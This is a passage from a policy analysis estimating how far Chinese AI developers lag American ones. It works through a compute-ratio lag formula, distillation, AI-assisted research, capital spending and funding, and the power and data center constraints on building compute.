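lag in years = (ln R + d × ln a) / (ln g + ln a)

A six-month delay would increase the lag from eight months to almost 12. The effect is large because the methods are improving so fast.

A follower with less compute may also gain less from the same method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small models trained with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the LSTM, an older design. Epoch reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested brought small gains that did not depend on scale. They conclude that progress in methods has favored developers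 with more compute.

If that is still true, a Chinese developer could copy an American method perfectly and still benefit less from it. But the evidence for today's models is weak. The experiments used at most about 10^18 calculations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trends to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch also thinks that much of the progress attributed to methods came from better training data, which those experiments did not test.

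### How the prediction compares with observed lags

The predicted lag of eight months is near the upper end of the observed range, so Chinese developers may get more out of each chip than the formula accounts for. The table shows how much more, if the true compute ratio is 10 to 1 and the current values of g and a are right.

| Observed lag | Ratio that would produce this lag | Chinese efficiency relative to American |
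|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 to 1 | 4.1 times |
| 6 months | 5.9 to 1 | 1.7 times |
| 9 months | 14 to 1 | 0.7 times |

Only the shortest estimates of the lag require a large advantage in efficiency to explain them. If the lag is six months, errors in the estimates of compute or algorithmic progress could explain the whole difference.

Azhar and Petrovic say that scaling laws (the measured relationships between compute and performance) would put Chinese models more than two years behind, while the real lag is six to eight months. From this they infer that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as the laws predict. But their calculation seems to assume that methods don't improve. With their own compute ratio of 8 to 1, the lag formula gives 20 months if the follower gets no new methods and seven months if it gets them. Most of the efficiency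 they call unexplained is probably ordinary progress that developers in both countries share.

Differences between companies are harder to explain. The formula predicts a lag of less than five months for ByteDance, at a ratio of about 4 to 1. Moonshot's compute isn't public, but if it has about as much as the average leading Chinese developer other than ByteDance, the predicted lag is ten months. Epoch AI's index puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 only about four months behind at its release in July 2026. Either Moonshot is unusually efficient or it has more compute than the average.

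#### Why the lag fell as progress sped up

The formula also helps explain why the lag was longer in 2024. If progress speeds up for everyone, g × a rises, and the same compute ratio produces a shorter lag. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index rose by 6 points per year before the first reasoning models, such as o1-preview, and by 14 points per year afterward.

When DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, it was only three points behind the best American model. But American progress had been slow, so DeepSeek-V2 was roughly level with GPT-4, which was then almost 14 months old. Kimi K3 was further behind when it came out, at five points, but GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's level only four months earlier.

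### Published research and efficient designs

Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution who testified to a House committee in April, describes several techniques that Chinese developers use to save compute:

- In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token, so a large model costs less to run. Chinese developers rely on this design heavily.
- DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces the computation and memory a model needs to relate each token to earlier text. Zhipu has adopted it.
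- Moonshot developed another form of attention that handles up to a million tokens with much less memory.
- Alibaba and Moonshot store parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones. Some research finds that such low precision makes models worse.

Methods like these spread quickly because Chinese developers publish detailed reports and release their models' weights. Azhar and Petrovic report that an earlier DeepSeek technique cut the memory used to keep track of previous text by 93%, and that the whole industry adopted it within a year. Because of this openness, the smaller companies can also avoid repeating one another's experiments, which matters more when chips are scarce.

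But American developers can read the same papers. A published method lowers the compute both sides need, so it shortens the lag much less than a method that only Chinese developers have. The best American methods, which companies mostly keep to themselves, lengthen the lag. Published Chinese research is therefore a better explanation of why Chinese developers keep pace with one another than of why they do better than the formula predicts.

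Many of the savings reduce the compute needed to serve users, which helps training indirectly. Suppose a developer spends half its compute on serving and then halves the compute needed for each answer. This frees a quarter of its chips, and moving them to training would increase its training compute by 50%. At current values, that increase is worth 1.4 months of lag. The gain would be smaller if lower prices attracted more users.

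Chinese developers still want more advanced chips, despite their efficiency. Ostrovsky quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money "has never been the problem for us" and blamed the bans on shipments of advanced chips. His complaint fits the formula, which implies that three times as much compute would bring a Chinese developer almost four months closer to the frontier. The developer can't buy that compute, however much money it has, if nobody is allowed to sell it the chips.

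### Distillation

A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, can avoid much of the work of finding good training data. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Savings that large are unlikely for frontier models, but if distillation halved the compute a Chinese developer needed, it would still shorten the lag by 2.3 months.

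Distillation helps a follower more than a leader because it makes a level of capability cheaper to reach only after a stronger model has reached it. A developer that relied entirely on distillation could get close to the frontier but not pass it.

American companies say Chinese developers have used distillation on a large scale. In an early 2026 report, Anthropic attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, according to Chan. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, and by April the American companies were sharing information to prevent more. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models.

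The companies are well placed to detect suspicious use of their own models, but they can't tell from their records how much the answers improved a Chinese model. They also benefit commercially from restrictions on their competitors. Some users reported that a DeepSeek model identified itself as ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the model could have picked this up from the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

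Chan thinks the distillation campaigns are serious but do not fully explain Chinese progress. He points to technical reports describing innovations that American researchers recognize as real. The analysts Osmonbekov cites also say distillation isn't the only explanation. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky he would expect a bigger gap without distillation but did not estimate how much bigger.

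The crackdown on distillation, which partly prompted Ahmed's warning of a nine-month lag, may show how much distillation shortens the lag. By the formula, losing every rented chip would add only about 1.3 months. If the lag grows from around four months to nine, tighter chip rules can therefore explain only part of the increase, and the loss of distillation would be a likely cause of the rest. The effect may take time to appear, because developers can keep using answers they have already collected and can learn from American open-weight models, though these are weaker than the best closed ones.

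### AI-assisted research

So far, the formula has used a fixed rate of progress in methods. If AI systems do more of the research, that rate could depend on compute. A developer with more chips could run more of these systems, and the better methods they found would let the same chips run more or better ones.

Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research. Epoch AI measures these returns with a number, r. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, their output rises in proportion to efficiency, and the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. The second doubling requires twice as much new research as the first.

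| Value of r | Gain in research speed after the first doubling | Time for the second doubling | Time for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 15 months | 18 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 8.5 months | 6 months |

If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and an early lead in research could grow very quickly. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch notes that some of them assume software efficiency improves only threefold a year. If the true figure is closer to tenfold, those estimates of r are too low and rapid acceleration is more likely.

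The main reason for doubt is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. Epoch quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A thousand AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen this objection, because they suggest that much past progress came from using a few methods at ever larger scale. If so, existing estimates overstate how much research effort contributed.

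For this reason, Epoch's author is inclined to doubt that there will be a runaway acceleration, but says better data might produce gains without larger training runs. Current models also can't yet replace researchers. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. AI can speed up research well before it reaches that standard, so the result is stronger evidence against full automation than against Amodei's report of faster progress.

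Compute would matter to the American lead on either view, because the country with more chips can run more AI researchers if they are very productive, or more experiments if those are the bottleneck. The size of the advantage depends on how fast the resulting methods spread. If AI-assisted research let American developers improve their methods 30-fold in a year while Chinese developers managed tenfold, a compute ratio of 10 to 1 would have the effect of 30 to 1 by the end of the year. If Chinese developers copied the new methods immediately, the effective ratio would stay at 10 to 1, and the lag in months would shrink because both sides would be moving faster.

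## Investment and revenue

American developers might have ten times as much compute as Chinese developers simply because their backers spend more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Google says the vast majority of its share went into computing infrastructure for AI.

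In the same quarter, Tencent spent $12.2 billion and Alibaba spent $7.5 billion, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. ByteDance doesn't publish its accounts, but in September it was considering raising its 2026 spending to as much as $70 billion, more than double the 2025 figure, according to 丁 (2026) in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, an article on ByteDance's borrowing.

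| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| ByteDance | $17.5 billion if spread evenly over the year | up to $70 billion |
| Tencent | $12.2 billion | no figure |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | no figure |

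On these figures, the four American companies outspent the three Chinese ones by 5.6 to 1. If ByteDance spent only half of the $70 billion, the ratio would be 7.4 to 1. Tencent's spending that quarter was also unusually high, at more than six times the level a year earlier, so the gap for the whole year is probably wider than 5.6 to 1.

### Why 23 to 1 misleads

A much larger ratio, often cited in this debate, comes from Stanford HAI, which reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1. These figures count financing deals for AI companies, such as venture capital rounds, but not what companies spend from their own profits. That omission distorts the picture of China more, because ByteDance has over half the compute of the top five Chinese developers and pays for it from profits and loans, while OpenAI and Anthropic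 have raised much of their money from investors.

The figure also leaves out Chinese government guidance funds, which invest state money in industries the government wants to promote. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. This 24-year total can't be added to one year's investment, but it can be compared with other multi-year totals. Private investment since 2013 has totaled $757.3 billion in the United States and $131.8 billion in China. American public contracts and grants for AI totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

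| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Private investment, 2013 to 2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 5.7 to 1 |
| Private investment plus state money, long-run totals | $777.7 billion | $315.8 billion | 2.5 to 1 |
| Capital spending of the largest companies, third quarter of 2026 | $210 billion | $37 billion | 5.6 to 1 |

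The 2.5 to 1 ratio is rough, since the periods don't quite match and the guidance funds may have used a loose definition of an AI company. It is also a weak guide to funding for frontier models, because state money seems to be a minor source of funds for the leading developers. The national AI fund supplied about 0.98 billion yuan, less than 2%, of the 51 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in June 2026, according to 钛媒体's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO*, a Chinese news brief. Capital spending better indicates who can pay for frontier compute. It shouldn't be added to private investment, since a developer often uses investors' money to rent data centers that a cloud company has already counted as capital spending.

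Prices also differ between the two countries. Labor and construction cost less in China, but equally powerful chips cost more. Google puts about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking and 35% into data centers. Suppose that construction costs half as much in China and that servers of equal power cost 50% more, as the Institute for Progress estimated for clusters of H200s. Infrastructure that costs $100 in the United States would then cost $115 in China (65 × 1.5 + 35 × 0.5), because servers and networking take up most of the spending. Adjusted for these prices, a spending ratio of 5.6 to 1 would become 6.4 to 1.

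Rising prices account for some of the growth in spending. Alibaba cited more expensive chip components as one reason it increased spending, and ByteDance faced higher memory costs when it raised its budget by at least 25% in May, according to Feng (2026) in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*.

### What Chinese developers have raised

Liang Wenfeng said in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem. The company then relied mainly on profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, but it can no longer do so. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, against 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to 黄 (2026, *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*). It closed its first outside funding round in June (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*) and raised another $15 billion in October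 (Gonzalez, 2026, *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*). Together the two rounds brought in about $22.5 billion, nearly twice the private investment that Stanford HAI counted for all Chinese AI companies in 2025.

| Company | Source of money in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Bank loan arranged in September | $29.6 billion |
| DeepSeek | Second funding round, October | $15 billion |
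| Alibaba | Share sale, August | HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) |
| DeepSeek | First funding round, June | $7.5 billion |
| Zhipu AI | Shares and convertible bonds, launched by September | $5 billion |
| Moonshot | Hong Kong listing, filed in September | about $3 billion sought |

DeepSeek now needs outside money but has had no trouble raising it. It raised the target for its second round twice. Most investors in the first round accepted shares without votes and agreed not to sell for five years, and Liang, the founder, put in about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to artificial general intelligence, a long-term aim that doesn't promise early profits. A founder desperate for cash could hardly have set such terms. 黄 reaches the same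 conclusion and describes a Hong Kong investor who was offered DeepSeek shares through eight different channels.

Lenders have been just as willing. ByteDance wanted to borrow $20 billion but enlarged the loan because banks offered more, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). The interest rate was lower than on its previous foreign loan. Moonshot's valuation rose from more than $30 billion in July to $50 billion in September, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). However, Osawa reports in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that new rules from Chinese regulators led Moonshot to dismantle its overseas holding company before it could list.

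### Would more money improve Chinese models?

Alibaba's response to the November export rule comes close to a real-life test of whether chips or money limit its investment. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term compute target and its total investment, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The 20-gigawatt target may shrink until Alibaba's own chips ship, according to Sean (2026) in *Alibaba Cloud*. Alibaba had sold $10 billion of shares only three months earlier, and a company held back by a shortage of money would not consider spending less because chips had become harder to get.

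Tencent had negative free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capital spending) of 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Without advance payments for computing power, it would have had a surplus of 16.9 billion, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), a Chinese report on Tencent's and Alibaba's results. Tencent therefore paid about 86 billion yuan ($13 billion) for compute in advance, which suggests it was more worried about supply than about cash. Its president, Martin Lau, said the new rule would lengthen the training of its next Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau told analysts, as Ganglani reports.

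The lag formula gives a rough value for the money. The estimate assumes that DeepSeek has 75,000 B300 equivalents, the average for leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance, and that an H200 costs $50,000, including its share of the server's cost.

| What DeepSeek does with its $15 billion | B300 equivalents | Effect on its lag |
|---|---|---|
| Can't buy any more chips | 75,000 | none |
| Buys 75,000 H200s, the reported limit per customer, for $3.75 billion | 105,000 | 1.1 months shorter |
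| Spends everything on H200s, with no limit | 195,000 | 3.2 months shorter |

If Beijing let DeepSeek buy H200s, a quarter of the October round would pay for all it could get under the reported limit. The rest could go to salaries, data and Chinese chips, which all help somewhat. But permission to spend the first $15 billion freely would improve DeepSeek's models much more than another $15 billion would.

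Money matters more over several years, because it can pay for a domestic supply. ByteDance has been spending a growing share of its budget on Chinese chips, according to Feng. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," Wu said in Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Wu also said that the current chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, can train very large models, and expected production to grow in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba has an interest in sounding confident because it plans to list T-Head on the stock market. The shortages of memory and factory capacity also affect T-Head.

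If those shortages ease, money could become the tighter limit even for ByteDance. Its profit was $20 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that rate it would earn $40 billion a year, but 丁 cites reports that it might invest $100 billion in AI in 2027. ByteDance drew up those plans before the November rule and may now struggle to find enough chips to buy.

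### How far American building depends on investors

The large American companies used to pay for data centers easily from their own cash. Their combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, though Google's figure also reflected a European fine and the cost of building up a stock of its own chips to sell.

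Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about $270 billion more than in 2026. If nothing else in their accounts changed, last year's $62 billion of free cash flow would cover less than a quarter of the increase. The rest would have to come from borrowing, new shares or faster earnings growth. Meta is already selling $35 billion of stock, according to Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

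The companies have also promised to spend well beyond 2027. Google's parent, Alphabet, has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations, together equal to more than five years of its capital spending at the 2026 rate. OpenAI depends even more on future income. Its $300 billion contract with Oracle for computing capacity, listed by Stanford HAI, runs for five years from 2027 and averages $60 billion a year. That is 50% more than the $40 billion OpenAI raised in March 2025, so it will need either a lot of revenue or a very large funding round every year.

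For now, demand supports the spending. Amazon's cloud business says it has sold its capacity into 2028, and Amazon expects that business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it lacked money. On this evidence, 10% more funding would not immediately get the largest American companies 10% more compute. A 10% cut would hurt more than a 10% increase would help, because the companies would have to cancel orders.

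A larger fall in funding would slow the growth of American compute, but developers would keep the chips they already have. Google expects to use its chips for six years. If developers' compute grew 3.5-fold this year, 71% of it is new. If they could afford only the same number of new chips next year, their compute would grow 1.7-fold. The effect on the American lead would depend on what happened in China. The table starts from a compute ratio of 10 to 1 and assumes that methods improve tenfold a year.

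| American compute grows | Chinese compute grows | Compute ratio a year later | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 10 to 1 | 8 months |
| 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 4.9 to 1 | 5 months |
| 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.9 to 1 | 7 months |
| 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold | 10 to 1 | 10 months |

The lag grows in the last row because a follower whose compute grows slowly takes longer to reach the leader's old level. A loss of confidence confined to the United States could therefore shorten its lead by two or three months, while one that hit both countries might lengthen it. The loss of confidence seems likely to spread to China to some extent. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is about 170 times its annual recurring revenue, which was $300 million in June according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Few investors would pay that much after a collapse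 in American AI shares. But Chinese compute depends less on funding than American compute does, so the scenarios in the second and third rows are a real risk for the United States.

### The loop between revenue and compute

A developer with more chips can serve more users. Users pay for subscriptions or for each request, and the developer spends the income on more chips. How fast compute can grow this way, without outside money, depends on three quantities:

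yearly growth = share of chips serving users × yearly earnings per serving chip / price of a chip

A hypothetical developer uses half its chips to serve users. Each of those chips brings in $50,000 a year and costs $10,000 to run, so it earns $40,000. If the developer spends these earnings on new chips at $50,000 each, its compute grows by 40% a year (0.5 × 40,000 / 50,000). To grow 3.5-fold a year, as the leading developers roughly do, it would have to earn $250,000 from each serving chip. Investors and lenders fund the difference because they expect earnings to catch up.

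Chinese developers have so far gotten very little of their growth from this loop. DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan ($71 million), or 4% of what it spent on infrastructure. At the June rate, a full year of Moonshot's revenue would buy 6,000 H200s if it had no other expenses. Alibaba does better as a seller of computing power, and its AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) in the third quarter. But the division that builds its models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan, more than the cloud division earned. 饶 reports that one cause was the rising cost of answering users of its Qwen app. Users who don't pay reverse the loop, because each one adds to costs and takes up chips.

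High running costs delay profits for American companies too. Meta describes its Muse model as very expensive to run and expects to profit from it only after making it more than ten times as efficient. But Amazon can rent out almost any capacity it adds, so new compute quickly brings in revenue for its cloud business.

Low Chinese prices can greatly weaken the loop. If the invented developer halves its prices, each serving chip brings in $25,000 and still costs $10,000 to run, so growth falls from 40% to 15% a year. Extra customers can make up for a price cut, but only if the developer has idle chips to serve them. Moonshot doesn't, since demand for Kimi K3 has strained its compute.

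Low prices do less harm when they come from efficient models. A developer that halves both its price and the compute needed for each answer can sell twice as many answers from the same chip and earn as much as before. Much of the Chinese price advantage probably comes from efficiency, though competition can remove the benefit. 黄 reports that OpenAI and Alibaba Cloud cut their prices sharply and soon caught up with DeepSeek on value for money. Open weights also hold prices down, because other companies can often run the same model.

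Moonshot has been discussing agreements under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi and share the revenue, according to China Money Network. The agreements could partly ease Moonshot's shortage of chips. It would earn money from American chips without buying or renting them, and could keep more of its own chips for training.

Higher prices would do little to improve Chinese models at present. If DeepSeek had earned ten times as much in early 2026, the extra income would have been about $640 million, which is small beside the $15 billion it raised in October, and it would have faced the same limits on buying chips. Low prices will hold Chinese developers back more if T-Head and Huawei can deliver large numbers of good chips in 2027 and 2028, because developers could then turn revenue into compute as directly as their American competitors do.

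## Electricity and data center construction

The largest American developers can afford the best chips and buy them legally, but they also need finished buildings with enough electricity. According to the newsletter ruima, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company was better described as short of power than short of chips. Chinese developers have plenty of electricity, but their domestic chips use it inefficiently.

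### Capacity and energy delivered

China added 543 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025, according to official data reported in Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). One gigawatt is about the output of a typical nuclear power plant. The United States added 53 GW, its largest total since 2002, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

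Capacity is the most power a plant can produce at one moment. Over a year, solar and wind plants can produce much less than they would at full capacity, because solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines need wind. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). The American total includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any.

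A fairer comparison uses average output over the year. American power plants produce about 500 GW on average. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, so its plants average about 1,200 GW. Wind and solar supply 22% of that, or 264 GW, from about 1,620 GW of capacity (the average of the totals at the start and end of 2025), so they run at about 16% of their maximum output. China's other plants run at about 47%. The table's figures for the United States are based on assumed rates of 25% for solar, 33% for wind and 50% for other plants.

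| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average output of all plants | about 500 GW | about 1,200 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | 543 GW |
| Solar and wind | about 33 GW | 434 GW |
| Batteries | 15 GW | little or none |
| Coal, gas, nuclear, hydro and other plants | about 5 GW | 109 GW |
| Average output of the new capacity | about 11 GW | about 120 GW |

China's advantage stays at about ten to one when capacity is converted to average output, because batteries inflate the American figure about as much as solar panels inflate the Chinese one. American companies planned to add 86 GW in 2026, but 79% of that is solar and batteries, so the average output would be about 18 GW. China also has 39 nuclear plants under construction and the United States has none, according to Wang in Freedom Frequency.

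China could also get more electricity from its existing plants. Its thermal plants, which mostly burn coal, have a capacity of just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). If their average output rose by five percentage points of capacity, they would supply another 75 GW. Grid operators need to hold back only some of this for the busiest hours.

The American grid has spare capacity at most times, but its operators have to plan for the busiest hour, and a data center that runs around the clock adds to demand in that hour. One solution is for data centers to cut their power use when the grid is under strain. A Texas law now requires large new customers to accept such cuts.

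Growth rates can make the American shortage look worse than it is. Arshad (2026) reports in *A 'mismatch in timing'* that data center demand is growing 19% a year while the grid is growing 2%. But if data centers use 5% of the country's electricity, 19% growth adds only about 1% to total demand. The mismatch is more serious where data centers cluster, and other customers also want some of the new supply.

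### How much power a million chips need

A site's power demand depends on the chips and on everything around them, such as processors, network switches and cooling:

site power = number of chips × power per chip / chips' share of site power

A B300 uses up to 1.4 kilowatts (kW). In Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI chips account for about 40% of a data center's power, so a data center needs about 3.5 kW for each B300, or 3.5 gigawatts for one million at full load. This estimate is probably a little high, because the Stargate data center that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, had only about 2 kW of computing capacity per chip (just over 200 megawatts for an estimated 100,000 slightly older Nvidia chips), though that may leave out cooling.

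Huawei's Ascend 910C needs about 2 kW, including cooling and other overhead, and in practice does about 24% as much work as a B300. Matching one million B300s would take 4.2 million 910Cs and 8.3 GW of power, or 3.3 million and 6.7 GW at the speed Huawei claims.

| | Power needed | Share of US average output added in 2025 | Share of Chinese average output added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million B300s | 3.5 GW | 32% | 3% |
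| The same computing from Ascend 910Cs | 8.3 GW | 75% | 7% |

A million B300s would need only 7% of new American generating capacity and 0.6% of new Chinese capacity. But data centers run day and night, so average output is a better measure than capacity.

Inefficient chips would be a serious problem for the power supply in the United States but are a minor one in China. The highest forecast for Huawei's 2026 production is only about 800,000 Ascend chips. These would need 1.6 GW, and China adds that much average electricity output in five days.

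### What delays American projects

A large American data center takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. The 147 MW first phase at Abilene took 13 months. The biggest problem for most operators is connecting to the grid, and the wait has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

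New power plants also wait for grid connections. In 2024 a typical plant of more than 20 MW waited 30 months for approval and another 35 months to start operating. Plants finished in 2007 took only 11 months to go from approval to operation. Most large data centers also need new or improved transmission lines, but the United States built only 700 miles a year from 2017 to 2021, about a third of the earlier rate.

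Equipment is also scarce. Large transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five, compared with one before the pandemic. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) also reports a shortage of skilled labor.

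#### Ways around the grid

Many operators generate their own electricity, usually with gas turbines or engines beside the data center. This can save a year or more because private plants don't enter the queue for the public grid. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of gas turbines, and Meta plans 400 MW of its own generation in Ohio. One developer near Amarillo, Texas, plans a private grid of nearly 17 GW, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*.

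On-site power costs more, pollutes the surrounding area and becomes harder to manage at several gigawatts, so most operators plan to use it only until they get a grid connection. Companies have other options. Meta is paying for an entire power plant that a utility will run. Other companies order transformers before they start building, pay deposits of 10–15% to hold a place in the queue for turbines, or buy Chinese electrical equipment.

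Data center projects still need permits. Oracle planned to run a New Mexico campus on gas turbines, but state regulators doubted that the emissions would stay within the limits Oracle had requested. In March 2026 the state also refused to let the site's gas pipeline cross state land. Oracle switched in April to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas. In May federal officials opened a full review of the pipeline's route. Oracle had promised delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site's first power in 2029.

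### How many projects slip

In early 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30–50% of the data center capacity due worldwide that year would be late. At least 16 GW was due, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and large sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build. In July, Patrizio (2026) still reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that half the capacity could be delayed.

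Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the estimate for the United States, where Sightline counted about 12 GW due in 2026. They say satellite images show the two largest cloud companies alone building more than 5 GW. They also argue that the projects described as late are mostly announcements by inexperienced developers without financing, equipment or a grid connection, and that nobody should have expected them in 2026. Their forecast for the end of 2026 changed little in the six months to June, by about 1% for sites that the largest companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

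Both firms sell data on the industry, and neither publishes enough for an outsider to check. But their findings can both be true, because many announced projects can run late while the ones that developers are counting on stay close to schedule. This fits what happened in 2025, when 26% of the 110 projects in Sightline's data were late, according to Latitude Media, yet nearly 6 GW came online, the most ever, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

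The length of delays to serious projects varies widely. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius was due to have 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW. Its first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four, which was still fast for the industry. The New Mexico campus is about two years late.

### Could a shortage of power erase the American lead?

CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* calls power the binding constraint on AI progress and expects national advantage to depend on turning electricity into useful AI work. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* warns of a severe near-term electricity shortage. On this view, China could overtake the United States because it can build power plants fast enough and the United States can't.

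Others think electricity costs too little to stop companies from building. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give figures for a 100 MW American data center worth about $10 billion over its life, which spends less than 5% of its yearly revenue on electricity. Doubling the electricity price would cost the owner $441 million, while opening a year late would cost about $550 million. Owners should therefore be willing to pay twice the usual price for electricity to open a year sooner, which explains why they accept expensive on-site gas power.

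This argument is convincing about price but less so about shortages. If turbine makers have sold out until 2029, a higher bid only moves one buyer ahead of another. Factories will expand in response, but that can take two to three years. Until then, a lack of equipment can slow American construction even though every company could afford the electricity.

The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a slowdown. If American compute grows 3.5-fold in a year, new chips supply 2.5 of every 3.5 units at the end of the year. If half of the new chips have no power, only 2.25 of those 3.5 units are in use, and a 10 to 1 American lead in compute falls to 6.4 to 1. The table assumes that Chinese compute keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and that methods improve tenfold a year.

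| Share of the year's new American compute without power | Compute ratio | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6 to 1 | 0.5 months shorter |
| 26% (the share of projects that were late in 2025) | 8.1 to 1 | 0.7 months shorter |
| 50% | 6.4 to 1 | 1.5 months shorter |
| 100% | 2.9 to 1 | 4.2 months shorter |

American compute has grown quickly even with a quarter of projects late, so these losses would add to the usual delays. A year without any new compute would remove only about half of the eight-month lead that the formula predicts. A power shortage could therefore erase the lead only if it stalled construction for about two years while China got enough chips to keep its compute growing at the same pace.

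Power therefore limits American developers, though it is hard to tell whether they will run out of it before chips. The Institute for Progress's production forecast implies that American customers would get about 5.2 million B300 equivalents in 2026. At 3.5 kW each, these would need 18 GW, more than the 12 GW that Sightline expected to open, but at 2 kW each, as at Abilene, they would need only about 10 GW. Nadella's remark suggests that power is the tighter limit, as does Microsoft's cut to its 2026 spending forecast, which it made because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The largest American companies probably run out of powered buildings slightly before they run out of chips, and money can relieve part of the shortage.

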